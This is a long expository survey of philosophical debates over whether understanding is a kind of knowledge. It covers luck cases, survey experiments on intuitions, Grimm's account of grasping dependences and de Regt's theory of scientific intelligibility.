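Carter and Pritchard explain the difference by Pritchard's view that understanding is an achievement. In their illustration, a farmer looks at a big hairy dog and believes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one hidden behind the dog, so his belief is true, but not because of his eyesight. If he instead looks at a real sheep, in a field where he could easily have been looking at such a dog, he is right because he can see. If understanding requires only this sort of success, he can have it even when he could easily have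 been wrong. Knowledge, on their view, also requires that he could not easily have been wrong.

Pritchard and Grimm may disagree less about understanding than they appear to. Both can say that the woman who asked the real officer understands why her house burned down. They disagree about whether she knows that the wiring caused the fire. Pritchard denies that she does, and Hawthorne's example of the children is a problem for that view. If the child with the right book knows that Vienna is the capital of Austria, it is hard to see why the woman with the right informant lacks knowledge. Pritchard can reply that most epistemologists say the driver among the fake barns lacks knowledge too. But the driver and the child seem lucky in much the same way, and people's intuitions about the two cases conflict.

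The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a different argument for separating understanding from knowledge, based on misleading evidence. Suppose someone correctly explains to you how a car engine works, and you then hear, falsely, that this person is unreliable. Many philosophers think that such evidence can make you lose your knowledge. Hills and Finnur Dellsén argue that you still understand the engine, since you grasp how it works and it does work that way. If they are right, you can have understanding without knowledge even when the source and the environment are both good.

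Khalifa agrees with Grimm that luck matters to both knowledge and understanding, but he treats understanding as a matter of degree. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it, and a person's understanding improves as her belief in the explanation becomes safer. Khalifa can therefore say that the Comanche reader has some understanding, but less than someone who read the same book in a good library, without deciding exactly how many bad books it takes to destroy her understanding. Oddly, though, his view implies that a librarian could improve the first reader's understanding by removing the bad books before she arrived, even though the two readers may give the same answers to every question about the Comanche.

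Belkoniene defends the middle position in *Rational Understanding* (2023). He argues that understanding and knowledge differ in their sensitivity to luck, so a person can understand a phenomenon without knowing the central claims about it. He also analyses knowledge as a type of understanding, which reverses the usual order of explanation.

### Asking people about the cases

Grimm and Kvanvig both rely on intuitions about particular examples. Wilkenfeld and colleagues tested whether other people share those intuitions. They ran five experiments with adults in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read a short story and rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that its main character knew or understood something.

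The first experiment used four versions of the chestnut story. In one, Becky was right in an ordinary way, and in another she was wrong. In the "lucky environment" version, the blacksmith usually struck just after the heat had burst the chestnut, but this time he swung a few milliseconds too early and broke it himself. In the last version, Becky had accidentally eaten a hallucinogenic plant, and her hallucination matched what was happening. Each participant rated either whether Becky knew why the chestnut exploded or whether she understood why. The researchers analysed answers from 154 people, after excluding 133 others, nearly all of whom had failed comprehension questions.

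The lucky environment made no significant difference to either rating. The hallucination lowered both to about the middle of the scale, and a false belief lowered them much further. The ratings for knowing and understanding did not differ significantly in any of the four versions. The results were similar when another 46 people rated both states. In a variant, participants judged whether Becky knew, or understood, *that* the chestnut exploded. The average ratings were 6.62 for knowing and 6.50 for understanding in the lucky environment, and 4.22 and 4.33 when she was hallucinating.

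Since Grimm had devised the chestnut case, the researchers also tried Kvanvig's examples. Eighty people read about Richard, who could explain the orbit of Mercury. Some read that he had learned about it in the normal way, and others that lightning had formed him in a swamp with his beliefs already in place. The swamp story slightly lowered ratings of whether he knew and whether he understood, and it lowered both equally.

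In the fourth experiment, 82 people read about Rebecca, who took a book about the Comanche from a library shelf. In the lucky version, she was reaching for one of the many inaccurate books when somebody else took it, so she settled for the only accurate one. Participants rated whether she knew and understood why the Comanche dominated the plains, and whether she knew and understood the history of their dominance. Luck had no significant effect on any of these ratings. Overall, participants were somewhat more willing to say that she knew than that she understood, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Kvanvig's account.

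In the fifth experiment, Rebecca had a worse source, a book whose author had hallucinated everything in it while on drugs, though all of it happened to be true. The 98 participants gave her lower ratings than for a well-researched book on knowing why, understanding why and understanding the history. Their ratings of whether she knew the history did not fall significantly. So where luck affected knowledge and understanding differently, it lowered ratings of understanding more.

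These results count against Kvanvig but only partly support Grimm. Most participants were willing to say that Becky, in the lucky environment, understood why the chestnut exploded, which Grimm had denied. They were just as willing to say that she knew why. The results give much more support to his claim that understanding and knowledge go together. But the evidence for that claim consists largely of failures to find a difference between the two, and with about 20 people in each group, the first experiment could have missed a small one. The researchers acknowledge both problems, though the repetition of the result across several stories strengthens the evidence.

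Carter and colleagues suspected that people trained in philosophy might answer differently. Two of the three, Carter and Pritchard, had already argued in print that understanding is not a kind of knowledge. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk and philosophy blogs, and 448 remained after exclusions. Each participant read one of eight stories. Four of the stories concerned understanding why, and these formed two pairs, each with one story that involved environmental luck and one that didn't. In the first pair, Fiona asks a real fire officer why her house burned down. The officer is surrounded by impostors in one version and by other real officers in the other. In the second pair, a scientist named Kate uses an instrument from her table to test what caused a chemical reaction. Either all the instruments work, or someone has tampered with every one except the one she uses.

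Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether the character understood why the event had happened and whether she knew what had caused it. Across the whole sample, luck made no significant difference to either rating in either pair. Kate's understanding, for example, received an average of 5.66 with luck and 5.57 without. The averages for both pairs combined look different when divided by training:

| Participants | Understands why, with luck | Understands why, no luck | Knows the cause, with luck | Knows the cause, no luck |
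|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graduate degree in philosophy | 5.58 | 5.60 | 5.67 | 5.88 |
| Master's or doctorate in philosophy | 5.35 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 5.49 |
| High self-rated expertise in epistemology | 4.64 | 5.85 | 3.55 | 5.38 |

The second row matches what Pritchard would predict. Among people with a graduate degree in philosophy, luck lowered ratings for knowledge by about three quarters of a point and left ratings for understanding almost unchanged. But this is weak evidence, because their drop in knowledge ratings was not significantly larger than the much smaller drop among everyone else. The two groups differed more clearly in separate stories about someone following instructions to change a lightbulb or build a kite. In those stories, luck reduced the philosophers' ratings for knowing that the instructions were correct from 5.85 to 4.40, while the other participants' ratings hardly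 changed.

The bottom row fits Grimm's view better. People who rated themselves highly expert in epistemology gave lower ratings for both knowledge and understanding when luck was present. Carter and colleagues suggest that these participants had absorbed the traditional view that understanding is knowledge of causes. This is possible, but Grimm found in 2006 that the epistemologists who wrote about understanding mostly rejected that view. The group had only 24 people, so their answers are weak evidence for either side. Carter and colleagues call their analyses of training exploratory and say that others need to repeat them.

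The lightbulb and kite stories also produced an unexpected result. Participants were more willing to say that Charlie knew *how* to change a lightbulb when he had luckily picked the only accurate manual (5.80) than when every manual was accurate (4.93). It is hard to see how luck could have improved his skill. Carter and colleagues suspect that asking about two states in a row encouraged people to rate them differently. If so, some of the differences between understanding and knowledge in their study may also come from how they asked the questions.

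Experiments like these can test a philosopher's claim about what people would say, but not whether those people are right. They make it difficult for Kvanvig to rest his case on the ordinary use of "know" and "understand", and they show that people without philosophical training do not share the usual verdict about fake barns, on which Pritchard relies. Kvanvig's theoretical argument, that understanding consists in how a person connects her true beliefs, does not depend on a survey. Philosophers might be better than other people at noticing fine distinctions, as Carter and colleagues suggest, or they might have learned to see cases as their theories require. It is much less clear how to check an intuition about knowledge than how to check eyesight, which scientists can test against other instruments.

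Another problem is that the story about Fiona leaves out whether she can see how bad wiring sets a house alight. She learns only that faulty wiring caused the fire. Participants might therefore take "understands why" to mean "knows why" and give both the same rating. Wilkenfeld and colleagues reply that people distinguish the two in other circumstances. In their earlier experiments, when someone's explanation was true but shallow, people were more willing to say that she knew why something happened than that she understood why. But neither team varied both how well a character grasped an explanation and how luckily she had acquired it.

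## Grimm from 2006 to 2020: what it takes to grasp a dependence

A man finds that the speedometer, the tachometer and all the other gauges in his 1991 Volkswagen have stopped working. A mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. He has excellent reason to believe her, so on most accounts of knowledge he now knows that the gauges failed because of the switch, but he can't see how a bad switch would cause this.

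Grimm used this case in 2006 to raise a problem for his own view. He had just argued that luck can destroy understanding as it destroys knowledge, and he wanted to conclude that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Knowing something involves believing it, and believing a claim seems to consist in assenting to it. Understanding would then be assent too, most plausibly to a claim of the form "A because of B". The driver has assented to such a claim, but he doesn't seem to understand what is wrong with his car.

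### Saying yes and seeing how

Grimm uses an example from mathematics to argue that accepting more claims wouldn't be enough for the driver to understand. A teacher tells a student that a certain proof explains a theorem, and that the key to the proof is that one element is divisible by another. The student trusts her and accepts this, but he doesn't see why the theorem depends on it. She spells out another step, and he accepts that too without getting any closer to seeing why. He could go on accepting statements for ever, like the Tortoise in Lewis Carroll's story.

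A simple theorem shows what he is missing. The sum of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by three because it is three times the middle number. A student could memorize that sentence, but one who sees why the middle number matters can also work out that the sum of five consecutive numbers is divisible by five, for the same reason, and that the sum of four is not divisible by four, because there is no whole number in the middle.

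Following Woodward, Grimm proposes that grasping how A depends on B is an ability to answer what-if questions. He borrows Brian Skyrms's image of "wiggling" one variable and foreseeing how another will wiggle. The driver does badly on this test because he can't say whether the headlights should have failed too, or whether the gauges would work again if the mechanic ran a wire around the switch.

Grimm argues that understanding can still be knowledge, even if grasping seems very different from belief on this account, because some beliefs already include an element of grasping. His model is a priori knowledge, which does not rest on experience. A child who accepts that 2 + 2 = 4 because her teacher said so knows it, but not a priori. Another child, who sees that the sum could not be anything else, knows the same truth in a richer way, and we still count this as knowledge. Grimm thinks understanding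 why something happened is knowledge of this richer sort.

A referee for the journal objected that the driver does understand that the gauges would have worked if the switch had been good. Grimm was sympathetic, and suggested in a footnote that nobody can really assent to "A because of B", rather than just say the words, without some ability to answer what-if questions. If so, the driver understands a little, though much less than the mechanic. This idea fits poorly with Grimm's original use of the example, but his later papers develop it.

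### A relation in the world

Eight years later, Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* defended the idea, at least as old as Aristotle, that to understand why something happened is to know its cause. Someone can know the relevant facts and still not understand. A father may know that his son has broken out in hives and is struggling to breathe, and that the boy has just eaten peanuts, without connecting the two. Kim and the philosopher David Lewis thought he was missing a further proposition, that the reaction is happening because of the peanuts.

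Pritchard's child, who hears that faulty wiring burned the house down, is a counterexample to this version of the idea. Alison Hills added another. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, and that someone learns this from a reliable authority. He may still be unable to say whether it is wrong to eat fish, or animals that farmers have treated well. Hills holds that he knows why eating meat is wrong but does not understand why.

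Grimm replies that Lewis and Kim were mistaken about what a person grasps. In his arithmetic example, someone who trusts a calculator knows that 207 + 86 = 293, and if a friend adds that this is necessarily so, she can accept that on trust as well. But she still doesn't see, from the numbers themselves, that together they could not make anything else. Laurence BonJour, a leading defender of a priori knowledge, once assumed that such insights are into propositions, but later called this "a serious mistake". Grimm thinks it is also a mistake to assume this about insights into causes. A person who understands why the house burned down has grasped a relation between the wiring and the fire, and so can see how a change in one would have changed the other. She will usually also believe a proposition that describes the relation, but she believes it because she has grasped the relation.

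This is the externalist view, though Grimm allows that a person may really be grasping her mental model of the relation. On Greco's distinction, the model would be the vehicle of her understanding and the relation would be its object.

Grimm uses "cause" broadly enough to cover every kind of dependence, and he regards the choice between "cause" and "dependence" as a matter of terminology. He also softened his case against lucky understanding. When people judge whether someone has an ability, they care less about how she acquired it, so perhaps knowledge of causes is also compatible with luck. In his next paper on the subject, though, he again required a reliable connection between a person's grasp and the world.

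### Maps that a mind can vary

In *Understanding and Transparency*, Grimm (2015) described what goes on in the mind of someone who grasps a dependence, borrowing the notion of a causal map from the psychologist Alison Gopnik. A map of the coffee spill has a point for whether the knee nudges the table, a point for whether the cup spills, and an arrow from the first to the second. It may also have points for the time of day, the music in the coffee shop and the colour of the cup, but no arrow runs from these to the spill. A map of the US House of Representatives would work the same way, with far more points and arrows.

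Grimm argues that it would not be enough for a person to accept such a map on an expert's word, as the driver accepts what the mechanic tells him. The points on the map are variables, which can take different values, so the person has to be able to change one value in her mind and work out which others would change with it.

Suppose a machine has three numbered dials. Dial Z sets dial S to twice its own value, and S sets dial X to one more than S:

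S = 2Z

X = S + 1

The arrows on the map run from Z to S and from S to X. Here is what the machine does when someone interferes with it:

| What happens | Z | S | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Someone turns Z to 5 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Someone forces S to 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Someone forces X to 20 | 3 | 6 | 20 |

Forcing S to 4 breaks its link with Z, so Z stays at 3, but X still follows S and falls to 5. Someone who grasps the map can work out every row. Someone who has only heard that X is 7 "because of S" knows that S makes some difference to X. She can't say what X would be if S were 4, whether Z would move as well, or how to bring X to 9 by turning Z. (She would have to turn it to 4.)

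A third person might know only the formula X = 2Z + 1. She would be right about X whenever someone turned Z, as long as nobody set S directly. But if someone forced S to 4 while Z stayed at 3, she would wrongly predict that X stays at 7, because her formula doesn't show which variables depend on which. This is a good reason to prefer Grimm's maps to the ability to predict alone.

Someone who has memorised the table is a harder case for Grimm. She can answer four what-if questions without working anything out, but she can't answer questions about settings that aren't in the table, so Grimm can say that she understands very little. Memorising a larger table would let her answer more questions, but it probably wouldn't improve her understanding of the machine. How she reaches her answers seems to matter, as well as how many she gets right. Grimm's talk of "seeing" how changes will turn out suggests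 that he would agree, but he doesn't say what the seeing adds.

Grimm thinks a person can grasp a dependence without being able to put it into words. He cites experiments by Susan Carey and her colleagues in which infants of 7 to 10 months watched a bean bag fly out from behind a screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, the infants looked longer if nobody was there, as though they had inferred that someone must have thrown it. In Gopnik's experiments, children as young as two or three worked out which blocks made a machine play music, and whether a block's shape, colour or size was responsible. The second result is better evidence for Grimm because the children sometimes tried blocks on the machine themselves. The infants' longer looks show only that they expected to see someone, not that they could have answered a what-if question.

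### Hills, Strevens and Dellsén on grasping

Hills asks for more than Grimm does. She says understanding requires an ability she calls cognitive control. A person who has it can follow an explanation, give it in her own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. The man who had nothing to say about fish could not draw those conclusions. Grimm's infants could not give an explanation in their own words, but that requirement seems better suited to judging whether a person understands than to saying what her understanding consists in.

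Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, asks what it takes to grasp the properties mentioned in an explanation. He describes a beginning physics student trying to explain why a block slides down a frictionless slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down, the slope pushes on it at right angles to the slope's surface, and the two forces add up to one that points down the slope. Beginners find the second force puzzling because the slope doesn't seem to be doing anything. With enough drill, the student can learn to draw this force correctly on every diagram of a slope, and then her belief about it is true, justified and safe. But she still won't know where such forces act in an unfamiliar arrangement of objects.

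Strevens concludes that she has a poor grasp of this kind of force, and that grasping a property is simply being able to recognise instances of it. A person's grasp improves as she recognises more kinds of instances and makes fewer mistakes. A child who has just learned the definition of a prime number can recognise that 41 is prime. Strevens says she firmly grasps what it is to be prime, even though she can't use the idea to prove or explain anything.

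This is narrower than Grimm's account, and Strevens only suggests that it will extend to the causal relations between properties. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since answering a what-if question about S requires being able to tell which dial is S. But the student with the slopes raises a concern for Grimm's account. She could probably answer many what-if questions about steeper slopes and heavier blocks, so a test of those questions would overestimate her understanding.

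Dellsén, in *Beyond Explanation*, is closer to Grimm. He holds that a person understands a phenomenon if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependences it stands in. The more accurate and comprehensive her model, the better she understands. Dellsén uses "grasp" as a placeholder for whatever relation a mind has to its models, so he leaves Grimm's main question open. He disagrees with Grimm about explanation. On Grimm's view, anyone who understands something would seem to have an explanation of it, but Dellsén points out that a model also records which things do not depend on one another. A customer who discovers that the music has no effect on the cups improves her model of the coffee shop, but she still can't explain anything new.

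Lynch makes a point in *Understanding and Coming to Understand* that applies to all these proposals. Grasping sounds like something a person does at a particular moment, but understanding is a lasting state, like belief. The mechanic still understands ignition switches when she is asleep. She also keeps her abilities, so they are a better model of her understanding than momentary acts of seeing.

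### Does ordinary knowledge need the same abilities?

Because understanding involves abilities, several philosophers have inferred that it is more like knowing how to do something than like knowing a fact. Strevens mentions a reply by Emily Sullivan, who argued in 2018 that these abilities depend entirely on knowledge of facts. Someone who knows an ordinary fact, such as that a sparking battery started a fire, can usually answer questions about the fire, draw conclusions from what she knows, and spot the same danger in another house. These are abilities to judge correctly, and they have little in common with the ability to swim. On Sullivan's view, understanding requires more of these abilities than ordinary knowledge does, but not a different kind of ability.

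Sullivan's argument supports Grimm's conclusion that understanding is a kind of knowledge, but it challenges his claim that assenting to more and more propositions cannot produce a grasp. If the driver came to know enough further facts about the switch, he could answer the what-if questions. Grimm could point to the student who accepts every step of the proof and still doesn't see why the theorem is true. Sullivan could answer that a student who can't do anything with a step hardly knows it, which is close to what Grimm himself suggested about the driver. The disagreement is then about how much a person can know by taking someone's word for it. Khalifa, who denies that grasping is anything special, can welcome this result.

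### How much mechanism does a person have to know?

Pritchard thinks that the child has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, and so doesn't understand why the house burned down. Grimm thinks that the child does understand to some extent, though much less than the fire chief, provided he sees that the house would not have burned if the wiring had been sound. Grimm compares the child to a cook whose eyes water as he chops onions. The cook knows that the onions are making his eyes water, not the time of day or the colour of his shirt. A chemist knows that chopping releases certain sulphur compounds into the air, so she can also predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would make his eyes water, and that an onion without them would not.

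Grimm asks why the chemist's explanation should be enough if the cook doesn't understand why his eyes are watering. Someone could also demand the underlying physics, and then almost nobody would understand anything. Grimm later added the example of a father who sees his daughter point the remote control at the television and understands why it has come on, though he couldn't say anything about how the signal travels.

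Skow, in *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)*, denies that knowing the answer to a why-question is sufficient for understanding why. For example, a schoolgirl dips blue litmus paper into vinegar and it turns red. She knows that it turned red because vinegar is an acid, but she might still say that she doesn't understand why.

Grimm can point out that she knows a fair amount, including that plain water would have left the strip blue and that lemon juice would have turned it red. Perhaps she has a second question in mind, why acids turn litmus red at all, and can't answer it. This seems the best way to reconcile the two intuitions, and it also fits Grimm's maps. The chemist's map has an extra point between the onions and the tears, just as the machine has S between Z and X, and each extra point lets a person answer more questions.

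Even so, if the standard is low enough that the cook and the schoolgirl understand, then nearly everyone who knows the cause of anything understands too, including the driver with the dead gauges, whom Grimm introduced as someone who knew the cause and did not understand. Wilkenfeld and colleagues found that ordinary speakers also distinguish knowing a cause from understanding when an explanation is shallow. Grimm can say that in such contexts people reserve "understands" for those who understand well. That is plausible, but then the interesting question is how much a person understands, and Grimm's only measure of that is the number of what-if questions the person can answer.

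### Can one person give another understanding by telling?

People routinely pass on knowledge by telling each other things. If understanding is knowledge of causes, as the Aristotelian view holds, it should be just as easy to pass on. Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, sees this as a problem for the view because it conflicts with the widespread intuition that understanding involves seeing something for oneself.

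Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, had emphasized this intuition in the 1980s. In *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, Grimm (2019) quotes his remark that every schoolboy knows the difference between accepting that certain propositions prove a theorem and seeing how they hang together. Burnyeat wrote that seeing how they hang together is "something one can only do for oneself". Hills reaches a similar conclusion from her view that understanding is an ability. Hardly anyone learns to swim or ride a bicycle from an explanation, and she thinks that being told something is not normally enough to understand it either.

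Grimm had written in support of Burnyeat's point, but by 2019 he thought that philosophers had relied too heavily on difficult examples, such as quantum mechanics. He describes waiting at Paddington Station in London for an Underground train to King's Cross. When a voice announced that a passenger's illness had delayed the train, everyone on the platform understood why it was late. Similarly, when a friend arrives late and says "traffic", that is enough for you to understand why.

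Someone might object that the passengers understand very little. Grimm replies that a person who passes on a mild case of flu has still passed on the flu. The passengers can now rule out a strike or faulty equipment and build on what they learned. They learn so much from one sentence because it slots into what they already understand about trains and illness. Grimm takes the phrase "slot into" from Ken Boyd, who defended a similar view of testimony in 2017.

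Grimm adds that knowledge doesn't pass automatically from speaker to hearer either. If a linguist tells you that phonemes can take variant allophones, you will learn nothing unless you know what those words mean. He compares telling someone something to giving them a corkscrew, either whole or in parts. Many philosophers think a speaker hands over knowledge whole and understanding only in parts. Grimm thinks a speaker always hands over parts, and how easy they are to put together depends on the hearer.

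Grimm is right that telling often works, and he accepts Burnyeat's point that nothing a speaker says can guarantee that the hearer will see the connection. But he plays down a difference between knowledge and understanding. To learn a fact from someone, a hearer mostly needs to know what the words mean and have reason to trust the speaker. The driver met both conditions and still couldn't see how a bad switch would stop his gauges. Suppose the mechanic now adds that the gauges get their current through the switch, and that the contact feeding them has worn out while the one for the engine still works. If the driver has ever wired a lamp, he will probably see the connection at once, but if he knows nothing about circuits, he may just accept this too without seeing it.

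## De Regt from 2004 to 2017: theories that scientists can reason with

The driver may feel satisfied when the mechanic's explanation finally makes sense, but Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science, thinks this feeling is no part of understanding. He argued this in 2004 against J. D. Trout, who had warned that overconfidence and hindsight often make people feel they understand things when they don't. De Regt agreed with Trout about the feeling but thought he had overlooked the skill of working with a theory, which people also call understanding and which scientists need.

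The feeling of understanding isn't sufficient for understanding. Many people in Europe and North America feel that they understand why summers are warm, because they think the earth is closer to the sun then, but it is farthest away in early July. The feeling isn't necessary either. An engineer who has traced a hundred cracked welds to rapid cooling understands why the next one cracked, even if she feels nothing.

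De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (2009), report that philosophers of science disagree about whether the experience of understanding has epistemic value. De Regt thinks it has "no epistemic function". Petri Ylikoski thinks it does real damage, and he regards peer review partly as a defence against scientists who feel that they understand more than they do. Peter Lipton and Grimm think the "aha" experience has some epistemic value. A chemist's sense that an idea fits might well be a sign that the idea is worth pursuing, which is more than de Regt allows, but she would still need another way to find out whether she understood.

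### What it takes to use a theory

De Regt also distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding a theory. In *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?*, De Haro and de Regt (2018) argue that physicists can understand theories of quantum gravity in which space and time are not fundamental, in the sense of being able to reason with them. But experiments have not yet confirmed these theories, so nobody can claim to understand much about the world through them.

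De Regt thinks that understanding a phenomenon always requires a theory that the scientist can use. Like Grimm in the case of the driver and his ignition switch, he denies that knowing a cause is enough, but his main argument comes from how scientists build models.

Quantum mechanics, for example, does not contain a description of a real hydrogen atom, so a physicist has to build a model of the atom, perhaps by treating its nucleus as a point and ignoring some small effects. De Regt follows the philosophers Nancy Cartwright, Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison in holding that such models connect theories to phenomena. Neither the theory nor the data determine which simplifications to make. Scientists learn to make them well through training and practice, and De Haro and de Regt doubt that strict rules could ever replace this skill. If explaining things is an aim of science, and scientists can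 explain things only with theories they know how to use, then science needs such theories.

De Regt calls such theories intelligible. *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) defines intelligibility as "the value that scientists attribute to the cluster of qualities" that make a theory easier to use, in at least one of its representations. De Regt calls it a value because it depends on what particular scientists can do with the theory, and isn't a property of the theory alone. The qualities include simplicity, an appeal to causes, and being easy to picture, but no single one is required. The definition mentions representations because scientists can write some theories in several ways. For example, a student who gets lost working out the forces on a roller coaster may find the same problem easy when she thinks about energy, although both methods belong to Newtonian mechanics.

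This definition provides no way to check whether a theory is intelligible to a given group, so de Regt proposes a test. A theory is intelligible to scientists in some context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without calculating them exactly. "Qualitatively" means that they can tell what sort of thing will happen, or whether a quantity will go up or down, but not necessarily by how much. The consequences have to be characteristic of the theory, so noticing that quantum mechanics implies that atoms exist would not count. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) adopted the test because people can apply it to results without inspecting how anyone reached them, and de Regt has since helped to propose a benchmark for people and machines.

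Passing the test is sufficient for intelligibility, but de Regt does not claim it is necessary. He designed it for the mathematical theories of physics, and he expects other sciences to need other tests. Botanists who failed it might still find their theory intelligible.

De Regt's criterion for understanding builds on this. Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, is empirically adequate, and is internally consistent. An explanation is empirically adequate if it agrees with what people observe, and internally consistent if it doesn't contradict itself. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt denies that the theory behind the explanation must also be true. He accepts explanations of many kinds, including causal and unifying ones.

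Following Thomas Kuhn, de Regt calls adequacy and consistency "values" because scientists may weigh them differently. Physicists learned a great deal from Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, for instance, even though it relied partly on classical physics and also broke some of its rules. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) used an earlier version of the criterion, under which people can understand a phenomenon if an intelligible theory of it exists. The 2017 version is stricter because somebody must also have used the theory to build an explanation.

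### Heating a sealed gas

De Regt's favourite illustration is the kinetic theory of gases, which James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann developed in the nineteenth century. In this theory, a gas is a vast number of molecules that move according to Newton's laws. If someone heats a gas in a rigid, sealed tank, the molecules move faster. They strike the walls harder, and they strike more often because they cross the tank in less time. These collisions produce the pressure on the walls, so the pressure must rise.

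A calculation shows by how much. Take a molecule of mass m that bounces back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart. Each time it hits one of the walls, its momentum changes by 2mv. It returns to that wall after travelling 2L, so it makes v/2L hits per second. Its average force on the wall is the product of the two:

2mv × v/2L = mv²/L

The pressure is therefore proportional to the average of v², and so is the absolute temperature. If the gas goes from 300 K to 360 K (about 27 °C to 87 °C), then

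new pressure ÷ old pressure = 360 ÷ 300 = 1.2

and the pressure has risen by 20%. The typical speed has risen by only about 9.5%, since the square root of 1.2 is about 1.095. The molecules hit the wall 9.5% harder and 9.5% more often, and 1.095 × 1.095 is about 1.2.

On de Regt's account, the first piece of reasoning, the one without numbers, shows understanding. A pupil who has memorised the rule that pressure is proportional to temperature can divide 360 by 300 without knowing what happens inside the tank. Someone who reasons from the heating of the molecules to their effect on the walls has recognised a consequence of the theory by thinking about what it describes. The 20% figure matters because experimenters can compare it with a gauge reading to find out whether the explanation is empirically adequate.

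The pupil could also have memorised the sentences about faster molecules and harder blows, which appear in many textbooks, so a less familiar question would be a better test. For example, the pupil could be asked what happens if the tank has a lid that slides freely. Someone who can reason with the theory will see that the harder blows push the lid outwards until the molecules, with more room to move, hit it less often and the pressure inside no longer exceeds the pressure of the air outside.

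Qualitative reasoning has limits even in this simple case. If the tank held the same number of heavier molecules at the same temperature, each would have more mass but move more slowly, and it isn't obvious which difference would have the larger effect on the pressure. The formula shows that the two effects cancel, because temperature fixes the average of mv², so the pressure stays the same. De Regt can accept this limit, because a scientist can recognise many of a theory's consequences without being able to foresee them all.

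The example also shows why he thinks that explaining takes judgment. De Regt (2019) points out in *From Explanation to Understanding* that the ideal gas model does not follow from the kinetic theory. Physicists had to choose how to simplify gas molecules so that they could apply Newton's laws to them. They later built more detailed models, including one that represents two-atom molecules as tiny dumbbells, which can spin as well as move around. A physicist who pictures this can tell, before calculating anything, that such a gas will need more heat than a gas of single atoms to warm up by one degree.

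### Kelvin's models and the argument over quantum theory

De Regt calls his account contextual because different scientists need different qualities in a theory before they can reason with it. His evidence comes mostly from the history of physics. Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, said that the test of whether we understand a subject in physics is "Can we make a mechanical model of it?" In lectures at Baltimore in 1884, he pictured a molecule as nested shells joined by springs and used the picture to work out how light passes through matter. He said he couldn't understand Maxwell's electromagnetic theory of light because he couldn't make a mechanical model of it all the way through.

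Kelvin's approach was popular and, as the kinetic theory shows, often successful. But it failed with quantum theory. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues produced matrix mechanics, which used arrays of numbers to predict the light that atoms give off and offered no picture of an electron moving around a nucleus. Erwin Schrödinger objected that it lacked *Anschaulichkeit*, a German word for both being easy to visualise and being intelligible. People cannot help thinking in terms of space and time, he wrote, and "what we cannot comprehend within it we cannot understand at all." His own theory of 1926 used waves to describe electrons. Many physicists found it far easier to use, partly because they had learned to solve wave equations as students and had never worked with matrices.

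Heisenberg replied by proposing a different standard for understanding. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024) quotes his 1927 statement that physicists understand a theory when they can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases, and have checked that applying it never produces contradictions. De Regt's own test is very close to this, and he acknowledges that these debates inspired him. Although his test resembles the standard of one side, Schrödinger's followers could pass it too, by picturing waves. De Regt rejects only Schrödinger's claim that nobody could understand a theory without such a picture.

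Pictures remained useful afterwards. In 1925, while Wolfgang Pauli insisted that a newly discovered property of the electron had no classical description, two Dutch physicists imagined the electron as a spinning ball. Physicists still call the property "spin", though an electron can't be a ball turning on its axis. De Regt presents the episode as an example of the power of visualisation.

A critic could accept all of this history but reply that it may show only that physicists disagreed about what understanding requires, or that some needed more help than others to reach the same understanding. De Regt's answer depends on his argument about models. If a physicist can't apply a theory without a picture, she can't use it to explain anything until she has one, so the picture is more than a teaching aid. He and Dieks treat the rival philosophical theories of explanation in the same way. They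 hold that causes and unification both help scientists to reason, but that understanding doesn't always consist in either.

### Made-up stories, designers and shadows

Khalifa reviewed de Regt's book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* in 2017. He admired it but doubted that its criterion for understanding phenomena excludes enough. His first example was the just-so story, an explanation made up to fit known facts. A writer might claim, for instance, that people enjoy looking at lakes because ancestors who liked lakes camped near water and survived droughts. The theory of natural selection is intelligible to biologists, and the story is consistent and fits the one fact it was made to explain, but it is hard to see why such a story should give anyone understanding.

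De Regt could reply that empirical adequacy requires more than agreement with one fact. If the story were true, people whose ancestors lived in very wet places might care less about lakes, and the writer has not checked whether they do. But Khalifa observes that de Regt makes this reply harder to give by treating adequacy as a value that scientists may apply differently from case to case.

The difficulty remains in the newest statement of the theory, *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues 2026), which compares nine disciplines, from theoretical physics to psychology. De Regt and his colleagues think that psychological theories provide "how-possibly" explanations, which describe how something could have come about without establishing that it did, and that the criterion would have to be broadened to cover them. But a just-so story also describes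 how something could have come about. The obvious solution is to say that such an explanation helps people understand how something is possible, and that understanding why it happened takes more evidence.

Khalifa also asked what it means for an explanation to be based on a theory. It can't mean only that the scientist had the theory in mind. De Regt doesn't require her to derive the explanation from the theory either, as the ideal gas model shows. Lawler writes in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility* that de Regt sometimes allows the theory merely to constrain the explanation. That seems too weak. The conservation of energy constrains every account of how a cat catches a mouse, but few people would call those accounts explanations based on physics. It would be better to say that an explanation is based on a theory if somebody built it by reasoning with the theory, as in the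 gas example.

What counts as a theory is also unclear. De Regt excludes intelligent design, the doctrine that an intelligent being designed living things, because nobody can use its principles to build specific explanations that fit the facts. Yet he accepts psychology and sociology, whose principles he admits are loose. Khalifa wonders whether they are any better than intelligent design at producing good explanations.

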